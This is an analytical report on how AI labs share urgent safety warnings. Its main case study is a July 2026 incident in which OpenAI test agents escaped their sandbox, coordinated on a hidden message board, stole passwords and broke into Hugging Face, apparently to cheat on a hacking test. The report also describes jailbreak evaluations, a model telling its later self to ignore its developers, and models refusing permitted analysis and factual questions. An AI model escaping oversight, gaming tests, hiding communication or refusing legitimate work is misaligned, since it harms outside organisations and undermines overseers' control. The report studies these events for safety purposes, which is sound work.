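The Forum depends on the companies for support, so it has reason to prefer voluntary sharing to strict reporting laws. But its concern about noise is reasonable, because a team that receives twenty vague warnings a week will soon stop reading them carefully.

### Four attempts to agree beforehand

If the labs settled most of these questions in advance, the reviewers would have less to decide in an emergency. The labs have tried several arrangements that settle some of them in advance.

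| Arrangement | What it lets people share | Who shares it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement, March 2025 | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Six member companies | No published deadline |
| OpenAI–Anthropic joint evaluation, 2025 | Results of safety tests on released models | Safety researchers at both labs | Public report at the end of the summer |
| Safety talks, 2026 | Not public | Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Several weeks of talks by mid-September |
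| Evaluators inside OpenAI, November 2026 | Depends on their terms of access | Four outside groups, including METR | Not public |

The Forum's agreement is the closest thing the labs have to a standing permission. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed it. Their experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what it should cover, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The result has three categories:

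- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards
- threats, such as a group trying to break into a lab's systems
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks or at acting autonomously

The agreement also limits how a recipient may use the information. Permitted uses include testing models, improving safeguards, detecting odd behaviour and looking for weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. A lab that learned of the Friday fault through the Forum could therefore search its own logs for it, but could not use the news to win customers.

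The Friday fault, in which a model tells its later self to ignore developers, seems to fit the agreement. The first category covers flaws that compromise a model's "safety, security, or intended functionality". But its examples are mostly attacks by outsiders, and a cautious lawyer might say that the signatories never meant to include a lab's own embarrassing discoveries. The Forum's 2026 brief gives some support for sharing it, because it recommends voluntary sharing of near-misses and early signs of trouble that are too minor for a formal report to a regulator.

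It is harder to tell whether the agreement would work overnight, because the full text isn't public and the Forum has not announced who at each company may send information or how soon anyone must read it. The Forum treats information sharing as a continuing exchange that prepares companies for future risks. It lists real-time work separately, under incident response, although a warning sent on a Friday would involve both.

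By February 2026, members had used the agreement to exchange information on security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no count of messages and no example of a danger averted. It planned to invite other frontier companies to take part. Even before the agreement, it had helped to notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published ways of defeating safeguards and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. Those researchers were introduced to their counterparts with their employers' approval, which few friendships between the labs have.

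The best-known use of the Forum in 2026 was against distillation. Bloomberg reported on 6 April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing their methods of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models, according to a summary in *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*. These methods are valuable secrets, because a copier who knew them could avoid detection. All three labs had publicly described the problem in February, so they may have taken about six weeks to start sharing defences, unless they had quietly started earlier.

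This shows that rivals can approve the exchange of quite sensitive information when they want to, but not that they would do so for the Friday fault. Copying costs all three labs money, and outsiders do it, so no lab has to admit a mistake. Even so, Meserole asked in June for clearer legal guidance on distillation in particular. If lawyers were still unsure about a case in which their companies' interests matched so well, they would probably be slower to approve a lab's admission of a fault in its own unreleased model.

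The joint evaluation of 2025 gave individual researchers more freedom within a narrower task. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, and each relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025). Researchers did not need fresh approval for each test. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted attempts to extract secret instructions very well, but did worse than its own o3 and o4-mini on tests of jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. The Claude models also refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

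Anthropic could use those results as a warning about its models' weak points. OpenAI learned less, since by its own account it was already working on most of the problems Anthropic found. The results came out on 27 August, about three weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-5, which had not been released in time to be tested. The researchers could have told one another about anything alarming much earlier.

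The access terms would not have helped with the Friday fault. They covered released models, while the Friday model is known only to its developer, and they let researchers send prompts but not read training logs. The permission was also easy to withdraw. Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products (Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the two events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, by then at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. The researchers got on well, but other people at their companies controlled the access.

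Much less is known about the safety talks that became public in September 2026. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters on 15 September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He compared this with how airlines help one another on safety, according to Claims Journal. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three had also discussed creating an industry standards body. OpenAI representatives said that talks with other companies had touched on pausing development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

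None of this gives a researcher permission to call anyone. A standards body might eventually write rules for urgent warnings, but it would more likely begin with testing and audits. The talks do make it easier to ask for such a rule, because a manager can no longer say that the company never discusses safety with competitors. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would also help by giving labs a narrow exemption from competition law for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to take data. In September, it looked unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

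Outside evaluators who work inside the labs could see a danger much sooner than those who wait for a published report. OpenAI has let four groups begin such assessments, and an evaluator with access to two labs might be the first person to notice that both have the same fault. But an evaluator would normally promise to keep each lab's information confidential and, unless the terms allow it, could not even hint to the second lab at what had happened at the first. Contact with evaluators can also get employees into trouble, as the METR case in a later section shows.

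A lab could fix much of this with a small change to the terms, letting an embedded evaluator tell other labs what kind of fault to look for without naming the lab where it appeared. Because there are only a few frontier labs, the recipients might guess which one it was, but they would learn less from a guess than from a log file. They also wouldn't suspect the evaluator, as they might a competitor, of using the warning to slow them down.

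### A rule for urgent warnings

The following rule is an illustration, not any lab's policy. It combines the Forum's limits on use with the joint evaluation's idea of giving a few named people permission in advance.

1. Each lab names four contacts, two in safety and two in security, and gives their names and telephone numbers to the other labs.
2. Any employee may bring a contact evidence of a danger that another lab may share, whatever project it comes from.
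3. If two contacts agree that the evidence deserves a call, either of them may warn the other labs immediately, without further approval.
4. The caller may share five facts: what to look for, where to look, whether it happened in a test or in real use, how sure the caller is, and how soon the other lab should check.
5. The caller may not share logs, working attack prompts, training methods or launch plans, and may not ask for a delay or offer one.
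6. The contacts send their legal team a copy or a written summary of the warning by noon the next day. The lab does not punish anyone for a warning that followed the rule, even if it proves to be wrong.
7. The other lab uses the warning only to find and fix the problem, and reports back within a week.

In the Friday case, the caller might say, "Search your model's summaries for instructions it has written to itself. We've seen this in internal use, we're fairly sure of it, and in your place we'd check this weekend."

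With the same 70 per cent chance of reaching each contact, the researcher would reach at least two of the four within the hour about 92 per cent of the time, so requiring a second opinion would add little delay. If the chance of getting permission were 92 per cent instead of 50, the Friday warning to a friend would succeed about 67 per cent of the time instead of 36. This figure assumes that the contacts at the two labs trust each other as friends do, so it would make sense to choose people who have already worked together.

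The rule protects fairly well against theft. A thief would learn almost nothing from the five facts, though a rival would learn that the caller's lab had probably seen the fault. The contacts are a bigger risk because they would need to hear about dangers from every sensitive project, which would make them unusually attractive to spies and recruiters. A lab could instead appoint one person in each sensitive project to describe a fault to the contacts without revealing anything else about the project. This would be safer, but one more person would have to be available before a warning could go out.

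Two contacts can still make the same mistake, so there would be some false alarms. Suppose staff spend ten hours searching the logs after each warning, and only one warning in twenty leads them to a real fault. The labs would then spend 200 hours for each fault they found, which is worthwhile if even a few of those faults are serious. False alarms become a much stronger objection if recipients respond to a hint by shutting down a product, as Anthropic had to do in June. Warning the lab that can check the problem privately makes a shutdown less likely, but the rule could not stop an executive from calling the government.

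Warnings about exploitable flaws are harder to make safe, because for some attacks an expert who knows what to look for can reconstruct the method within an hour, even without the prompt. The contacts should probably send these warnings only to the other lab's security contacts, who are used to handling such material. If the flaw also affects many smaller companies, four people at each of three labs cannot decide alone when to tell them, and the Forum or a government agency would have to make that decision.

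Lawyers would have approved the five facts beforehand, and the ban on discussing delays removes the subject that carries the most risk under competition law. They might still dislike the written record, because a regulator or a plaintiff could demand it. But without a record, the company would have to rely on two people's memories to show that they had discussed only safety. Lawyers may also fear that a warning would trigger a deadline for reporting to the authorities. In California that deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so withholding a warning from a rival would not extend it.

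A lab could also suspend the rule when its contacts most wanted to use it, for example in the week before a launch. The labs could agree that any company suspending the rule must tell the others the same day. Contacts at the other labs would then know that something might be wrong, although not what, and could start checking their own models. Company lawyers would probably object to that clause more than to any of the seven above, because telling their own staff to keep quiet would also alert the other labs.

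## How did word travel in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident?

The labs had published no rule like this by July 2026. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents took passwords, source code and a limited amount of private data, apparently to help them cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and announced it without knowing who was behind it. Nine days after the break-in, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible.

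### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is the main source on events inside the company. Hugging Face gave public notice on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mostly covers what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The table combines these three accounts, with times in UTC.

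| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Staff see an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run but advise that the run need not stop | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal software store, rebuild it and report a flaw to its maker, JFrog | OpenAI's incident responders; JFrog, about the flaw |
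| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not who did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | Neither company knows of the link |
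| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI to start stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen passwords, and the two find they are investigating the same attack | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a statement | Everyone |

Accounts differ on when the attack began because they date it from different events. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters that it started on 11 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, and METR gives the same date. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) gives 9 July, the date of the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction.

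Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, explains most of the difference. According to the timeline, the agents were inside the company's systems for roughly two and a half days, and their last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July. OpenAI dates the first leak from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 on 11 July, 2.4 days earlier. So the agents were preparing elsewhere on 9 July and got in on 11 July.

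Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents had already hijacked some Hugging Face user accounts in May. OpenAI confirms that the agents used exposed account credentials on 26 May but says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

The sources also disagree about when the companies first spoke. OpenAI's report dates its customer enquiry to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. Wolf and three other people told Reuters that the companies did not communicate until 20 July. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in Reuters' reporting but did not list them, according to an excerpt posted by skybrian. These accounts could all be roughly right if the enquiry went to customer support and never reached the people investigating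 the attack.

### Where the time went

The next table assigns each delay to one of the six steps a warning has to get through. Attribution (working out whose agents were responsible) replaces judging urgency as one of the steps, because nobody at Hugging Face needed persuading that a break-in was urgent. The delays overlap, so they can't be added together to get the total delay.

| From | To | Delay | Step |
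|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees the message board, about 26 May | Leaders of the incident response still don't know about it, 5 July | At least 40 days | Reaching the right person |
| First alert about ExploitGym, 27 June | OpenAI starts shutting ExploitGym down, 19 July | 22 days, with a short pause in early July | Acting |
| Break-in, 11 July | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours | Noticing |
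| Attack ends, 13 July | The companies match their evidence, 20 July | About 7 days | Attributing |
| OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about the passwords, 20 July | Hugging Face confirms the match, 20 July | Less than a day | Being believed |
| The companies match their evidence, 20 July | OpenAI's public statement, 21 July | About a day | Permission |

The longest delay was inside OpenAI. One team saw the message board in late May, and on-call responders saw it on Saturday, 27 June. But the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know that it existed or why it mattered, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, but it has not explained why they didn't.

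OpenAI then missed a great deal of activity. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, at least nine days before the alert they actually got. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident.

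The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, not on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out about the Hugging Face attack. Responders took five and a half hours that Sunday to start shutting down the tests, and in that time agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from one of OpenAI's data stores.

Hugging Face noticed much sooner. It stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which would mean it detected the attack on about the first day. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". This suggests the weekend had slowed it down too.

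Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could attribute the attack on its own. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files that its agents had stored in an account with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. With that much matching evidence, OpenAI did not need a personal contact at Hugging Face to vouch for it.

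Getting permission seems to have taken little time, though outsiders can't tell how long lawyers spent on the messages of 20 July. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to cancel the passwords, so deciding to call was much easier than deciding to warn a competitor would have been.

### Did anyone warn another lab privately?

There is no public evidence that staff at OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic or Google DeepMind privately alerted one another before 20 July, though some may have. An OpenAI employee who told a friend at Anthropic about the message board in June, for example, would have broken a confidentiality agreement, and both would have good reason to keep quiet.

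The closest thing on record to a warning through personal ties is a complaint from Hugging Face. It first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. On 16 July, Hugging Face said it was passing this feedback to the companies concerned. Someone at Anthropic may therefore have heard about the attack directly from Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could not yet have told them whose agents were involved.

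Anthropic learned what to look for from OpenAI's public statement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the start of Anthropic's search to Thursday 23 July, two days after the statement. By the next day the company had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest was from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

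Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations and to Irregular, the company whose test environments were involved, on Monday 27 July. Anthropic does not say why this took three days, but a weekend fell in between. By 30 July it still had not reached one of the three organisations. A company can struggle to find someone to receive a warning even when it has decided to send one and has the right to do so.

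Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a similar account. It had reason to check, because METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

### The demands for more detail

OpenAI's first statement left out a lot that other labs wanted to know. Forlini (2026) reported the complaints on 24 July in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models OpenAI had named worked together. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said the whole industry had to prepare for more incidents like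 this one.

John Schulman publicly asked for a detailed transcript. He co-founded OpenAI and still has former colleagues there, so he could have asked them privately. If he did, he did not learn enough from them to skip the public request.

OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report, without giving a date. On 28 July, a day after Hugging Face released a much longer account, OpenAI (2026) added seven points to its original statement. It named JFrog's Artifactory as the software through which the agents had reached the internet, so other labs that used it could tell where to look. It also said the agents had used accounts on four other services.

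The message board became public later still, on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, told the Black Hat security conference about months of communication between agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*). An OpenAI team had first seen it about ten weeks earlier. The full technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement, and showed that agents running on both of the models Greenblatt had asked about had used the message board.

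By then Greenblatt had seen much of the evidence himself. He and two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, starting on 29 July. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. It also gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for this work.

OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process. METR therefore could not establish who at OpenAI had known about the agents in May, or why they had not told the right people. That part depends on OpenAI's own account and Reuters' mostly anonymous sources. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

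METR also says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stands by its findings. A good relationship with a lab gave METR access to the evidence but also a reason to be tactful. One reader, commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of independence the US transport accident agency has. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings.

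### Would better personal ties have helped?

Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, and OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack 55 days later. For most of that time, the people who needed to talk to each other all worked at OpenAI, so a friendship with someone at Anthropic would not have fixed the delay. A friendship between someone on the team that saw the message board and someone in incident response might have saved weeks.

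OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of misbehaviour staff must report and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures are more reliable than depending on chance conversations between employees.

Ties between security staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face could have shortened the week it took to attribute the attack. If Hugging Face had sent the server name to a contact at OpenAI on 14 July, that person might have recognised it within the hour. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the name or whether it suspected OpenAI, but incident responders often send such clues privately to people they trust. An early answer might have prevented the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, though it would have been too late to save Hugging Face's data because the attack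 there was already over.

A friend at OpenAI could have helped Hugging Face sooner only if the friend had known that agents were using Hugging Face customers' accounts in May. A warning then would have given Hugging Face more than six weeks' notice. OpenAI says a team saw forbidden internet access around that time, but doesn't say whether the team saw which sites the agents were visiting.

A private hint could have helped the other labs start looking sooner. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software on 6 July, a day after responders began investigating the outage. If someone had also told Anthropic that day to check whether its test agents were reaching the internet, Anthropic could have begun its search 17 days earlier. Claude had used a connection left open by mistake, which was a different cause, but the same check would have worked. The hint would have revealed very little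 about OpenAI's models.

Before warning a contact at another lab, someone at OpenAI would have had to see the agents' behaviour as a danger to other companies. In late June the on-call staff did not think it serious enough to stop a test, so they had little reason to call a rival about it.

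## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers, and what did it change?

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who had once worked at Anthropic, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. About a month after METR published its findings, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026, saying the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the newspaper did not initially name the researchers but later did so, citing anonymous sources.

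All three had useful ties outside OpenAI, and between them they knew people at a rival lab, a government institute and an independent evaluator. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that they started the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability before they joined the company.

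### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules. On 1 October, it announced that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). After the letter appeared, the company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

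OpenAI also said that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). "Beyond" suggests that contact with an evaluator was part of the complaint. But when OpenAI described the violations to Fortune, it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

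The researchers deny misconduct. They write that they do not believe their dealings with outsiders ever went beyond what their jobs required, and Balesni calls OpenAI's explanation a pretext. Their individual cases are quite different.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer | Evidence that might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing | The messages OpenAI objected to, and the rules in force when he sent them |
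| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The materials he shared, their recipients, and what his managers approved |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Access logs and her requests to the IT department |

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said to METR or when, and put nothing in writing.

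The three also write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. That seems to conflict with the company's claim that the three violated clear policies. Both could be true if OpenAI had clear general rules about confidential information but had not worked out how they applied to an investigator it had invited in.

By Wang's account, her case did not involve an outside organisation. She says she had permission to access an executive's inbox for recruiting, and asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own. OpenAI's first statement mentioned policies on "accessing" information as well as handling it, which may refer to her. But she describes one mistaken click, while OpenAI says the three broke its policies repeatedly. If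 her account is complete, other employees have less reason to admit similar mistakes.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It may have good reasons, since describing a secret can reveal it and anything the company says could come up in a lawsuit. The researchers have not published the disputed messages and materials either, and their confidentiality agreements probably forbid it. METR presumably still has the messages Korbak sent it, but declined to comment on the dismissals.

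The researchers also deny rumours that they leaked the information behind a 1 September article in The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They write that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They had also heard allegations about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

Critics have pointed to the timing. On 12 September Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord with the White House in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after that, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Koch and co-authors Alex Turner and Amber Scorah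 see a contradiction between promising to share information with evaluators and firing people for allegedly doing so. But a company can give evaluators more access and still insist on deciding what they see, so the dates alone don't show why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

### Balesni's precautions

Balesni's account is the most relevant to personal warnings because he says he took roughly the precautions a careful researcher would take before contacting a rival lab.

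He was working on commitments between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. A lab that gives up a more capable but less readable design may fall behind a rival that adopts it, so each lab has more reason to hold back if the others do too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly that he wants "to prevent a race into unmonitorability". Koch notes that two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company describes as harder to monitor. Korbak had investigated why models of that class had become harder to monitor.

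Anyone arranging commitments between companies has to talk to people outside their own. Balesni says he did so in discussion with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported the work. He checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researcher in the Friday case would do much the same, asking a manager and then cutting the message down to what the rival needs to know, but would have only one night to do it, while Balesni probably had much longer.

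If his account is complete, these precautions did not protect his job. But his account doesn't rule out OpenAI's version. An employee can check in with a manager without getting approval for a particular document, and an executive may support a commitment between labs without knowing what the employee is sending out to bring it about. People can also disagree honestly about which details are sensitive, especially when one needs to persuade outsiders and the other has to protect a product.

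OpenAI might also have had more reason to worry about this work than about a warning, because an agreement between competitors carries more antitrust risk. Neither side appears to have mentioned antitrust law as a factor in the dismissal.

Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which would mean the company objected more to what he shared than to how much he talked. If it objected to how much he talked to outsiders, removing secrets from his materials could not have helped him. Other employees would need to know which it was, because they could respond to an objection about what they share by writing shorter and vaguer messages, but to one about how much they talk only by calling people less.

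### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

Wang wrote that the three "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". The closest earlier case is probably that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. In spring 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK relayed a report that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

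Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He says OpenAI's main complaint was about a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, which he says was already public. It called him unforthcoming because he could not remember who had received the document. It also objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders, including a think tank and a friend. He says such conversations were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues agreed.

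He believes the real reason was a different document, a memo he had written warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out Chinese spies. He sent it to the board after a serious security incident, and OpenAI gave him an official warning for doing so. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was why it wasn't just warning him again. He was about to become entitled to equity worth nearly $1 million. OpenAI offered it to him if he signed its exit documents, but he refused.

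OpenAI has said much less. More than a week after the interview, Mowshowitz had seen no reply from the company. It later told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, which contradicts his account.

Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say that they removed confidential details before sharing material with outsiders and that they followed OpenAI's usual practice. Neither is a neutral witness, because each is describing his own dismissal. Still, two similar accounts more than two years apart make it somewhat more likely that OpenAI's researchers and investigators have different ideas of what staff may share.

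Aschenbrenner's case also suggests that sharing something can remain risky for months. By his account, investigators went through all his communications and objected to a six-month-old document. A researcher who warns a friend at another lab and hears nothing from their employer for a few weeks can't assume the employer has accepted the disclosure.

### Are the remaining staff afraid to talk?

Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals, and how OpenAI handled them, have made their former colleagues afraid to speak and work with outsiders as they used to. Wang wrote that staff would conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The three presumably still know many people at OpenAI, so they may well be right, but they have an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm.

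Current staff have said little in public that would confirm or refute this. Forlini describes debate and controversy inside the company, so some employees were willing to discuss the case, at least among themselves. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and does not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI gave the memo to reporters, so it was partly a public defence. The memo doesn't show whether staff felt reassured, and those who didn't would be unlikely to tell a journalist.

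Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar complaint in 2024, when he told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Some of the caution the three describe may therefore predate October 2026.

Researchers' behavior would be better evidence. If the dismissals frightened OpenAI's safety researchers, they would probably attend fewer outside workshops and write fewer papers with people elsewhere. Joint papers take months to write, so it is too early to see a clear change in their number. Nobody counts private calls to friends at other labs, which may have stopped immediately.

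The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company said it agreed with their recommendations, but by early December it did not appear to have published any general rules on outside contacts.

OpenAI has agreed rules for one narrow kind of contact, between its staff and the outside assessors who began working inside the company under agreements of 16 November. If an employee approaches an assessor from Apollo, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, unless the company has already approved that employee, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can also ask to talk to other staff.

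Apollo may not publish what it learns from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These rules are strict, but an employee can at least find out what they are. They don't cover calls to a friend at Anthropic, and they make it unwise to take a private worry to an assessor, because OpenAI will usually hear about it.

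OpenAI has not used the researchers' dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, which was their most specific fear. METR is one of the four organisations with agreements, and OpenAI plans two assessments with it. In the first, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, setting its own priorities within agreed limits. The second would test OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models. Apollo, which Balesni helped to start, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months.

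But the access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, another of the four, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Korbak called the original promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied to such criticism that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have offered more access without the dismissals.

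### Strict rules and unclear rules

A researcher at any lab who sends an unapproved warning should expect to lose the job if the employer finds out, whoever is right about the dismissals. If OpenAI is right, it fired three people for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, and describing an unreleased model to a competitor without permission would break such rules too. If the three are right, OpenAI fired them even though outside contact was part of their work, so a researcher without permission would be in an even weaker position.

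A researcher who follows the procedures should be safe if OpenAI's account is right. But if Balesni's is right, general support from managers and executives may not be enough, and a cautious researcher would want written approval to send a specific message to a specific person.

Staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind can learn less from these cases, because their own managers would decide what happens to them. But they also have confidentiality agreements, and they will have read the same news stories. If their lab had no published rule on urgent warnings, they would have to guess how it would treat one.

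A strict rule can still allow personal ties. In 2024 Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, criticised the "Right to Warn" letter for asking that safety staff be free to disclose confidential information on their own judgment, which he thought could be "outright dangerous". He said the labs had always let staff worry about AI risk in public, with "just one red line" against sharing confidential information. Mowshowitz doubted this was the only red line.

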